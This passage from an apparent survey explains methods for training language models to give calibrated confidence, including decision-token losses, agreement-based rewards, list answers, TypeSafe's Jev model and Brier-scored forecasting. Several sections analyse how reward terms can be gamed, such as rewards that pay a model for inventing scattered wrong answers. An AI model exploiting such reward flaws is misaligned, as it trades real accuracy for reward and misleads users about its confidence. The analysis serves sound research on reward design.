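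RLVR was compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. This is the logarithmic score, so the expected score is highest when the model's probabilities match how often each label is right. The supervised models answered immediately because their training data contained no reasoning, while the RLVR models reasoned before answering.

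Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from the untrained models. After reasoning, the models gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 95 to 100 percent of the outputs, whether or not the decision was right.

To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. If the model were judging the answer, reasoning about another question should have made it less certain. The decision token evidently just copies the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability reflects how clearly the text states that conclusion.

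Yaldiz and colleagues identify one reason RLVR can't improve calibration, which is that the model produces no calibrated rollouts to reinforce. Another is that RLVR's reward ignores the probability, so it would not favor calibrated rollouts even if they existed. The researchers note that it would push a well-calibrated 0.7 upward. The lack of calibrated rollouts is a bigger problem for rewards that depend on the probability. If every rollout has a confidence of 0.99, a Brier term has almost no differences in confidence to reward.

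They therefore train the decision token directly. The usual GRPO update applies to the reasoning but skips the decision token, which has its own loss with a weight of 0.001. If the decision is right, this loss pushes its probability toward 1. If the decision is wrong, the loss pushes all the options toward equal probability, which is 0.5 each when there are two. Ma and colleagues similarly use separate rewards for the reasoning and the written confidence.

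The researchers chose equal probabilities as the target for wrong decisions to keep the label consistent with the reasoning. If training pushed the probability of a wrong label below an equal share, another label could become the most likely one, and the model would then output "Unsafe" after reasoning that supports "Safe".

This target leads to calibrated probabilities when there are two options, but not always when there are more. Suppose a filter sees many messages it can't tell apart, and 70 percent of them are unsafe. When it writes "Unsafe", the target for that label is 1 in 70 percent of cases and 0.5 in the rest, or 0.85 on average. When it writes "Safe", the target for "Unsafe" is 0 in 30 percent of cases and 0.5 in the rest, or 0.35 on average. If the filter writes "Unsafe" with probability 0.7, the overall target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7, so on average training keeps the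 probability at the correct value. Now suppose there are five options, one of which is right 70 percent of the time while the other four share the rest equally. The same calculation shows that the probability of the most likely option settles at about 0.44, far below the correct 0.7.

The models seem to have stopped well short of that point. The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three model sizes.

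| Test | Untrained | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR with decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.07 | 79.8%, 0.19 | 78.4%, 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3%, 0.12 | 86.9%, 0.05 | 91.1%, 0.08 | 92.5%, 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4%, 0.19 | 86.5%, 0.04 | 88.5%, 0.11 | 88.9%, 0.08 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8%, 0.19 | 83.0%, 0.09 | 84.6%, 0.15 | 85.4%, 0.10 |

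If the models are overconfident throughout, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, that is about 0.98 for RLVR and 0.92 for the decision loss. The decision loss keeps nearly all of RLVR's accuracy and removes roughly 30 to 60 percent of its calibration error, depending on the test. Supervised fine-tuning still has a lower ECE than the decision loss on three of the four tests. Some of its advantage may come from answering without reasoning, which leaves no stated conclusion for the decision token to copy. The figures for all the trained models are slightly too favorable because the researchers used the test set to pick the best checkpoint.

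A developer with some spare labelled data can instead correct a model's confidences after training with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy and reads the corrected values off it. Applied to the plain RLVR models, it lowered average ECE to 0.05 on OpenAI moderation and 0.08 on XSTest, better than the decision loss alone. Combining it with the decision loss gave 0.03 and 0.05. However, the curve can't reverse the order of two answers, so it can't help a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

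Developers could also keep rewarding the reasoning, with each chain's reward based on the probability the model gives to the reference answer after that chain. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions. A reward equal to the probability has the same expected value as a 0-or-1 reward, so it has the same bias toward certainty. A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability heavily penalizes reasoning that makes the model sure of a wrong answer. It also provides a useful training signal when the right answer is still very unlikely, while the plain probability provides almost none.

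Yaldiz and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see a calibrated filter's confidence scores could use them to find messages near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so they suggest keeping the scores internal.

### Agreement between free-text answers

If the decision token only repeats a conclusion, the model's uncertainty has to be measured another way, such as by having the model answer the same question several times and seeing how much its conclusions vary. This also helps with free text, where there is no single decision token. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the conventional way to score confidence in a free-text answer, which is to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. But a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "Annick Bricaud" and 0.4 to "Dr. Annick Bricaud". The method then reports a confidence of at most 0.5, although both answers name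 the same person and their probabilities add up to 0.9.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, count meanings instead of wordings. They sample several answers, use another language model to group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ (share of answers in the group) × ln(share)

The confidence is e^(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of different answers. It is 1 if all answers agree and 1/8 if eight answers all differ.

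This confidence is useful only if the model agrees with itself more often when it is right. RLVR doesn't encourage that, because it gives every wrong answer a zero, including one that the model repeats in every rollout. Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), therefore pays correct rollouts for agreeing with the others and wrong ones for disagreeing. If a is the share of the other rollouts that give the same answer and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

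R = c + λ[ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

where λ is the weight of the agreement term.

Suppose a model is asked in eight rollouts what year the Suez Canal opened. Three rollouts give the correct year, 1869, three give 1859, one gives 1867, and one gives 1871. Each rollout's answer can be checked for a match against the other seven.

| Answer | Rollouts | Others that agree | Agreement term | Reward with λ = 1 |
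|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 (correct) | 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 1859 | 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1867 | 1 | 0 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1871 | 1 | 0 of 7 | 1 | 1 |

The average reward is exactly 1. Training therefore makes 1869 more likely and 1859 less likely, and doesn't change the probabilities of the two isolated guesses. RLVR would have given all five wrong answers the same reward. The e^(−H) confidence for this group is 0.28, and it rises as the correct answers become more common.

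The agreement term alone would have had the opposite effect. Its average is 0.625, so the correct answers, at 0.29, fall well below it. The model would learn to avoid the right year and make up new ones. Yu and colleagues show why this happens by splitting the group's average agreement reward into two parts:

α × (agreement of correct rollouts) + (1 − α) × (1 − agreement of wrong rollouts)

where α is the share of correct rollouts. When α is small, the second part dominates, and the model can raise it by scattering its wrong answers. When α is near 1, the first part dominates, and the model can raise it by repeating itself. Neither part pays the model for replacing a wrong answer with a right one, which is why the reward needs the correctness term. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the agreement term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19 percent to about 3 percent within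 2,000 examples.

The correctness term also has to be large enough. If one rollout is correct and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the correct one earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the correct rollout earns more only if λ is below 1. They start λ at 0.8 and raise it to 1.2 during training, arguing that isolated correct answers become less common. At 1.2, even if two of the eight rollouts are correct and the other six give different wrong answers, each correct rollout earns 1.17 and each wrong one earns 1.2.

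The agreement term has a further problem, which they don't discuss. It equals 1 minus the distance between a and c, so it is the absolute error again, with agreement in place of stated confidence, and it rewards exaggeration in the same way. Suppose the model's favorite answer to some kind of question is right 40 percent of the time, and half of the other rollouts also give it. With λ = 1, it earns 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average, while an invented answer that no other rollout gives earns 1. If the favorite is right 60 percent of the time, it averages 1.1 and earns more than the invented answer. In principle, then, the reward trains the model to repeat its favorite whenever that answer is more likely right than wrong, and to scatter its answers otherwise. Such a model would separate good answers from bad ones very well, but its agreement rate would not match the 40 or 60 percent chance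 that its favorite is right.

In practice, training didn't go that far. Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on factual questions from HotpotQA and three other datasets. The table averages accuracy, ECE and the area under the curve (AUC) over all models and tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
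| None | 39.2% | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| RLVR | 41.0% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 33.7% | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 39.0% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CSR | 40.1% | 0.12 | 0.84 |

AUC shows the clearest gain, as expected from a reward that separates right and wrong answers. CSR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 22 to 27 percent, while RLVR raised it to 29 percent. The incentive to scatter may explain some of the difference.

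The comparison with the methods that write out their confidence is uneven. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question for CSR but only one for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. The RLCR model had also been trained to answer HotpotQA questions with source paragraphs, but here it had to answer without them. When Yu and colleagues gave every method the paragraphs, in a test with Qwen2.5-7B, CSR and RLVR both had an ECE of 0.09, and RLCR had 0.10. CSR still had the highest AUC, at 0.79, but RLVR was close at 0.78.

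CSR's advantage over RLVR on the original tests doesn't depend on the entropy formula. Yu and colleagues also computed confidence from the samples in four other ways, and CSR did better than RLVR in every comparison. One way used a classifier fitted to each model's own samples, which gave even the untrained Llama an ECE of 0.03. So a fitted correction can fix calibration here too, but CSR raised the AUC with that classifier from 0.75 to 0.79.

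Grouping the answers takes a lot of computation, because 16 answers form 120 pairs to compare. Counting shared words instead takes much less and changed the average ECE by at most 0.01. It worked less well on web-search questions, where answers are whole sentences and two correct ones may share few words. Yu and colleagues tested only short answers. Long reports and programs would need a judge that can compare them reliably.

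### Several answers in one response

Agreement between rollouts is misleading when a question has more than one good answer. If a patient's symptoms fit three diseases equally well, a model that names each disease in a third of its rollouts is right every time, yet its e^(−H) confidence is 0.33. CSR would also reward the model more for naming the same disease in every rollout.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to write a list instead. In a single chain of reasoning, the model considers several candidates and then gives K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is

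R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is among the accepted ones and qᵢ is its stated confidence. With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward. A list with duplicate answers earns nothing. If the question has only one right answer, a list whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses a separate reward for correct formatting.

In one example, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The model suggests pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. The dataset lists nine accepted diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The Brier penalty is therefore (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 0.42, and the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58.

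The formula adds up the correct answers but averages the penalties, so when K = 3 each answer's Brier term has a third of the weight of its correctness term. RLCR weights the two terms equally, which is the most weight the Brier term can have without rewarding deliberately wrong answers. The Brier weight in the list reward is well below that limit.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on medical cases, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. They compared it with a model trained with RLCR to give one answer, and they sampled that model three times.

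| | Medical cases | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per set, three samples | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Correct answers per set, one list | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| Accuracy of one answer, single-answer model | 55% | 17% | 27% |
| Accuracy of first answer, list model | 43% | 19% | 48% |
| ECE of one answer, single-answer model | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| ECE of first answer, list model | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
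| Tokens, three samples | 1,378 | 1,782 | 518 |
| Tokens, one list | 510 | 622 | 251 |

The lists contained more correct answers on all three tests and used less than half as much text. On medical cases, though, the first answer was right much less often. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't train the model to put its best answer first. The list is more useful to a doctor who wants to know what to rule out, but the single-answer model is better for someone who will act on one diagnosis.

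The programming result looks better than it is. The untrained model already got 37 percent of its first answers right when asked to write three programs, so asking for a list accounts for about half of the improvement. The count of distinct programs also includes near-duplicates. In one example, two of the three programs counted as different compare the lengths of the same two strings, and the only difference is that one stores the strings in variables first.

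Calibration failed on HotpotQA, where each question has one accepted answer. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, which implies that the right answer was certain to be on the list, but only 27 percent of the lists contained it. The Brier term should discourage this, but training didn't correct it. The rollouts may have rarely included lists with a low total, which would have left the algorithm little to reinforce, much as with the decision tokens that were always near 1. A list with confidences therefore needs to leave some probability for "none of these", at least on hard questions.

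When people disagree on a question, a model's probabilities can be scored against the distribution of their answers. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) has a model write a list of beliefs and their shares, and rewards it with a logarithmic score for how well the list predicts the answers and labels that annotators gave. The score is strictly proper, so an accurate distribution earns the highest expected score. But many different lists of beliefs imply the same distribution and earn the same score, so a high reward doesn't show that the model has found why people disagree.

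## TypeSafe's calibrated-decision training and the Jev model

Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities and scores instead of text. TypeSafe AI, a company in San Francisco, opened early access to it on 15 September 2026. The company says it trained Jev with its own method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD), which it presents as an alternative to training on human preferences. TypeSafe hasn't published the reward, so outsiders know about RLCD only from the company's descriptions, attempts to build similar models, and tests of whether Jev's probabilities match how often it is right.

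### Questions in, probabilities out

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, describes a request to Jev as a *state* and a set of questions about it. The state is text or structured data, such as a customer's latest message and recent card transactions. Each question has one of three types:

- A *Noul* question is a statement, and Jev returns the probability that it is true. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, reports that the name is short for Bernoulli, after the distribution that describes a single yes-or-no event.
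- A *Choice* question is a list of options. Jev picks one and gives a probability for each.
- A *Score* question asks for a rating on a scale whose levels the user describes. Jev returns the rating and the probabilities behind it.

Choice and Score also return a separate confidence figure. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the example of a program that asks whether a customer is requesting a refund. If Jev's confidence is above, say, 85 percent, the program asks a second question with the options "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". The programmer chooses this threshold, so answers given with 85 percent confidence need to be correct about 85 percent of the time.

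Jev answers all the questions in a request at once, without using one answer to inform another. TypeSafe gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. It recommends breaking a complicated judgment into simple questions and combining the answers in code, but calibrated answers to separate questions don't always combine into a calibrated one. If Jev gives a message a 0.6 probability of being a complaint and a 0.5 probability of being urgent, the probability that it is an urgent complaint could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, which is correct only if complaints are urgent as often as other messages. A developer who needs that probability would do better to ask for it in a single Noul question.

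Almeida (2026) writes in the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list, but it can still pick the wrong one. Tang and Zheng (2026) review the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models in *Typed Decision Models*, and mention another model of this type whose answers were always in the right format but correct only 55.4 percent of the time.

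According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe warns on its limits page that Jev doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that take several steps, and gets worse as irrelevant material accumulates in the state.

### How TypeSafe describes its training

Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, previously worked at OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions and led to ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware writes that he "co-wrote ChatGPT's core training techniques". That fairly describes the InstructGPT work, but he didn't invent RLHF, since Christiano and colleagues had trained systems on human comparisons in 2017.

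In the launch announcement, Almeida writes that RLHF optimizes for answers that people prefer, RLVR for outputs that a program can verify, and RLCD for answers with "epistemically honest probabilities". In a talk before the launch, summarized in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), he argued that the policy learns to sound certain because a reward model can easily recognize and penalize visible doubt. He compared this to mode dropping, in which a generative model stops producing some possible outputs and concentrates on a few. When an audience member asked whether TypeSafe's method was a form of RLVR, Almeida said it was not, because RLVR aims only at correctness.

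Reward models' bias toward confident wording supports part of this argument. But the models that Leng and colleagues trained were already very confident before reinforcement learning, so RLHF is unlikely to be the only cause of overconfidence. AI Engineer adds that, according to the InstructGPT paper, InstructGPT hallucinated less than the model it was trained from.

The comparison also leaves out methods with the same stated aim as RLCD. One is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues published in 2025 with its formula and proofs. Tang and Zheng list reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules, the kind of training RLCR uses, as RLCD's closest predecessor.

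TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture, training data or reward. The stated aim doesn't narrow down the reward much, since honest probabilities earn the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. The company's own evaluation also doesn't show whether the training achieved that aim. @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that TypeSafe compared Jev's answers with the average of two large models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

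A model can agree with larger models and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the two large models give an average probability of 0.9 to a group of statements, of which 70 percent are true. A model that also gives 0.9 agrees with them perfectly but is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A calibrated model would give 0.7, which this comparison would count as an error. TypeSafe may well have used different data for training, but a reward based on the larger models' probabilities would train Jev to reproduce their overconfidence.

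The abbreviation RLCD can also cause confusion, because Yang and colleagues used it in 2023 for "reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation", a way of making preference data. A model answers the same request twice, once with a prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and once with a prompt that discourages it, and the first answer is treated as the preferred one. This method is unrelated to TypeSafe or calibration.

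### A conjecture about the reward

Di Zhang has proposed a reconstruction of RLCD that extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists and combines it with a Brier term. This is a conjecture, because no published reward exists to compare it with, but it shows how a model could learn probabilities for options that the user invents.

The extension to longer lists is known as the Plackett–Luce model. Each option gets a score s, and the probability that it comes first is

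P(option i comes first) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A full ranking is a series of such choices. The formula gives the probability of the first place, then the same formula applied to the remaining options gives the second place, and so on.

Suppose the refund program's three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. For each option that could turn out to be right, the last two columns of the table give the logarithm of its probability and the negated Brier score over all three options.

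| Option | Score | e^score | Probability | Logarithmic term if right | Brier term if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Store credit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1.41 | −1.02 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2.41 | −1.33 |

The probability of the full ranking "refund, store credit, unclear" is 0.67 × 2.72/(2.72 + 1.00), or about 0.49.

If the training examples are labeled only with the right option, the Plackett–Luce term is the logarithmic score. Adding a Brier term gives a sum of two strictly proper scores, which is also strictly proper for any positive weights. With the Brier term, rare answers with a probability close to zero dominate the reward somewhat less.

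If the labels came from human judges' rankings, the probabilities would instead match how often judges put an option first, just as a Bradley–Terry reward model matches their choices between pairs. The Brier term would help only if its labels came from outcomes. The source of the labels therefore matters more than the choice between the two formulas, and TypeSafe hasn't disclosed it.

The formula also has a weakness if the model scores each option independently. Suppose "refund" and "other" both score 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the user adds "wants money back" and it also scores 0, each option gets one third, and the total probability of a refund rises to two thirds because the user listed it twice. A model that reads all the options together can avoid this. Tang and Zheng report that, for long lists, TypeSafe describes a procedure that scores the options independently and then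 explicitly chooses among them. None of the papers they reviewed tested how this affects the probabilities.

### The same probability at two firms

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a model can be calibrated only with respect to a particular data distribution. This is a problem for TypeSafe's claim that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, and no choice of reward can solve it. For example, two companies can define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of mail. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same message and question, so it may be calibrated for one and not for the other.

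Suppose the phrase "limited offer" appears in 35 percent of spam and 15 percent of legitimate mail at both firms, and Jev gives every message containing it a spam probability of 0.7. Spam makes up half of the first firm's mail and a tenth of the second's.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spam messages | 500 | 100 |
| Spam with the phrase | 175 | 35 |
| Legitimate mail with the phrase | 75 | 135 |
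| Jev's spam probability for these messages | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of them that is spam | 0.70 | 0.21 |

At firm A, 175 of the 250 messages with the phrase are spam, so 0.7 is exactly right. At firm B, only 35 of 170 are spam. If firm B deletes every message to which Jev assigns a spam probability above 0.5, about four in five of the messages it deletes for this phrase will be legitimate.

Tang and Zheng describe a result that fits this argument, in which Guo and colleagues used Jev to detect misbehaviour by other AI systems on several benchmarks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was low, at 0.047, across all the benchmarks combined, but the median ECE of the individual benchmarks was 0.168. Jev's average probability didn't follow the share of positive cases from one benchmark to the next, and the combined figure hid this because probabilities that were too high on some benchmarks offset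 those that were too low on others.

Molas's title overstates his argument. His objection rules out a promise of calibrated probabilities for every customer, but Jev could still be calibrated for some distributions. The same objection applies to any model used on data its developers haven't seen. The RLCR models, for example, had much higher calibration errors on unfamiliar datasets than on the kind of question they were trained on.

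Firm B could try to address this by writing in the state that a tenth of its mail is spam. A model that used this information correctly would lower its probabilities, but it isn't clear that Jev would. Molas cites posts on X in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, although the prompt said that the coin was fair. In a test that a user posted on GitHub, Jev was asked 400 times to choose the result of a fair die. It picked 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9 percent, and was right 19.0 percent of the time. Dice and coins are far from Jev's intended use, but these failures can't come from a difference between two firms' data, because the questions gave the odds.

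### Recalibrating on local labels

The practical answer to Molas's objection is one that he gives himself. A company can label some of its own data and fit a correction from Jev's probabilities to the observed frequencies. He recommends Platt scaling, which has just two parameters:

q′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b)), where z = ln(q / (1 − q))

The quantity z is the log-odds. The parameter b moves all the probabilities up or down, while a spreads them out when it is above 1 and pulls them together when it is below 1. In the spam example, firm B needs a = 1 and b = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A probability of 0.7 has a z of 0.85, so the corrected log-odds are −1.35 and the corrected probability is 0.21, which matches the table. The same correction turns a stated 0.95 into 0.68.

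One shift corrects all of Jev's probabilities here because the two firms differ only in how much spam they get. If firm B were an advertising agency, its legitimate mail would contain many more limited offers, and each phrase would need a different correction. Firm B can't calculate b from its spam rate alone because it doesn't know what mix of mail Jev's probabilities reflect, so it needs labeled messages. Molas suggests that a few hundred can be enough, only a few dozen of which would be spam at firm B.

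Like the isotonic regression in the previous section, Platt scaling corrects the probabilities but not their ranking of the messages. Molas considers Jev's ranking good, and advises developers to treat its outputs as scores and measure their calibration before relying on the numbers.

### Outside tests

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), a data engineer had Jev sort a public set of customer messages into 77 categories. Jev stated a confidence of 1.0 on 41 percent of the messages and was right on 97.5 percent of those. When its stated confidence was 0.6 to 0.7, it was right only 44 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy was 79.5 percent, its average confidence was 88.1 percent, and its ECE was 0.086.

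By a rough calculation from those figures, Jev's average confidence on all the messages it scored below 1.0 was about 80 percent, and its accuracy was about 67 percent. A developer who automated only the answers at 1.0 would have had few errors, but one who relied on the scores in the middle of the scale would have had far more errors than those scores implied.

Islam corrected the probabilities with a *temperature*, a single number T. The correction raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labelled messages reduced it only slightly further, to 0.058.

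The correction couldn't help with the 6.2 percent of messages where Jev had given the right category a probability of exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The zeros probably come from rounding. If each of the 77 categories had to receive at least 0.01, the favourite could get no more than 0.24, so Jev couldn't give a confidence of 1.0 without setting the others to zero.

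A study of police reports from Texas found the opposite error: Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. Rafe and Das had Jev extract facts about road accidents and compared its probabilities with about 2,400 human judgments. Tang and Zheng give the calibration slope, which corresponds to the parameter a in Platt scaling, as 1.63. If the other parameter, b, were zero, recalibration would change a stated 80 percent to 91 percent and a stated 5 percent to 0.8 percent. Because most of the facts were rare, overstating the small probabilities also overstated how often the facts occurred, at 4.8 percent instead of 2.7 percent. Recalibration reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

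The two results together support Molas's argument more strongly than either does alone, because Jev's probabilities needed to be less extreme on the banking messages and more extreme on the accident reports. A single correction for all of TypeSafe's customers would make Jev worse at one of the two tasks.

Results in medicine were mixed as well. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) tested Jev on 1,373 exam questions, 500 research questions, 915 diagnostic cases and 34 difficult cases from a medical journal. On the exam questions, Jev had the best calibration in the comparison, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.146. Jev gave just over half of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93.4 percent of these were right. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate when it answered a similar share of the questions and skipped the rest, so better calibration gave Jev no advantage in choosing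 what to answer. On the diagnostic cases, Jev's probabilities separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.645 against 0.768.

On another 162 exam questions, the right choice was to abstain by picking "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev did so in 10.5 percent of these cases and GPT-6 Sol in 8.6 percent. This is a more basic failure than giving a probability that is a few points off. Jev has to divide its probability among the listed options, and it evidently gave too little to "I don't know or cannot answer" when none of the others could be justified.

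How a developer asks the question also affects how well Jev performs. Molas cites a distil labs experiment in which Noul was much better calibrated than Choice on the same problem. Tang and Zheng report a similar result from a simulation of people's decisions, where asking a separate Noul question about each option and rescaling the answers worked much better than asking one Choice question. In another study they reviewed, Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions without changing the definitions. Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, so its answers depended on the names more than a user who writes careful definitions would want.

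Some of the testers have a commercial interest. Islam works for Verne, a firm that does engineering work for clients, and Molas offers services on his website. Both conclude that companies should test and correct Jev on their own data, work they could sell. However, the banking data is public and the whole test cost $0.094 in fees to TypeSafe, so anyone can check the figures cheaply. Tang and Zheng, of Northeastern University, reach much the same conclusion about local testing, but their review covers only papers from the first nine days after the launch, nearly all on a single version of Jev.

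### How much RLCD contributes

Even where Jev is well calibrated, the tests can't show that RLCD is the reason. The calibration might instead come from the model's size, its data or the way it outputs probabilities. Comparing Jev with other models gives some indication of how much of its calibration could be due to RLCD.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated seven political science studies with Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Jev had a lower ECE than GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks in which the models read texts and their answers were compared with human labels. Qwen had a lower ECE than Jev on the four of these tasks that involved comparing pairs, but a higher one on three of the four that involved assigning labels.

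In a larger comparison on social science texts, Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev was better calibrated than the written confidence of most language models, but not better than that of the best three. According to Tang and Zheng, fitting a single temperature made some cheap language models better calibrated than Jev. If adjusting one number is enough, a developer with a few labels can get most of the benefit of Jev's special training from another model. Jev's advantage is that it needs no labels and costs much less per answer than the large models.

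Jev has commercial rivals, such as Cloudflare's Clef, but the open models are more useful for judging the training because their makers have published how they trained them. Two of the open models in Tang and Zheng's review, this-that-model-1.0 and JevLite, learn from labelled answers with the logarithmic score plus a Brier term. When each label names a single right option, this is the same combination as in Zhang's conjecture. Neither model needs reinforcement learning, because each gives a probability for every option and the trainer can calculate the score directly, as with the decision tokens in the previous section.

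Ren and colleagues, who built JevLite to recognize scam calls, also tested how much it helps to output probabilities directly. For comparison, they trained the same base model to write its answer as text, then read the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This version gave a scam call a higher scam probability than a harmless call 95.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent for the version that outputs probabilities directly. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.050.

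An outside developer has also tried to reproduce RLCD itself on a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested the result, the training had raised the model's accuracy score by about eight points, less than the gap between the small model and larger ones without this training. TypeSafe's reward is secret, so this result is weak evidence of how well the original works. Tang and Zheng propose a better experiment, which would compare open models of similar cost after no training for the task, ordinary training on labelled answers, or training aimed at calibration.

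## Forecasts scored by what later happened

When a model learns to forecast, its training labels come from what later happens. If the model gives a 30 percent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, anyone can check in April whether the bank cut them. Nobody has to judge how well the forecast reads or compare its wording with a reference answer.

The model supplies only the probability q and doesn't choose the event, so it can't deliberately give a wrong answer the way some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained did. The Brier score therefore works without a correctness term when the yes-or-no event is fixed.

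### Ten thousand questions from a betting market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and ended with a probability. Its reward was the negated Brier score, and an output with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible score. In later runs, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

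They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and with ReMax, which also omits that division and subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each rollout's reward.

Ordinary GRPO pushed the forecasts to the extremes, with 39.3 percent within ten points of 0 or 100 percent. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Macron, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or contained gibberish. The researchers therefore added penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations when they trained on the larger set.

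The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. A second pass led to severe overfitting because the model learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast them.

The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions. A forecast of 50 percent on every question would have a Brier penalty of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
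| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40 percent of the gap in Brier penalty between the untrained model and the market. The trained models' lead over o1, a much larger model and one of the best reasoning models of its time, is less certain. It was statistically significant for ReMax, which had the advantage of combining seven forecasts, but not for GRPO without the division. A ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions had a penalty of 0.199, close to o1's.

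Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets. For each question, a model bought one share in the side it considered underpriced. A share cost the market price plus one cent for fees, and paid $1 if that side won. The ReMax model spent $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12 percent. The same procedure with o1's forecasts made $39.

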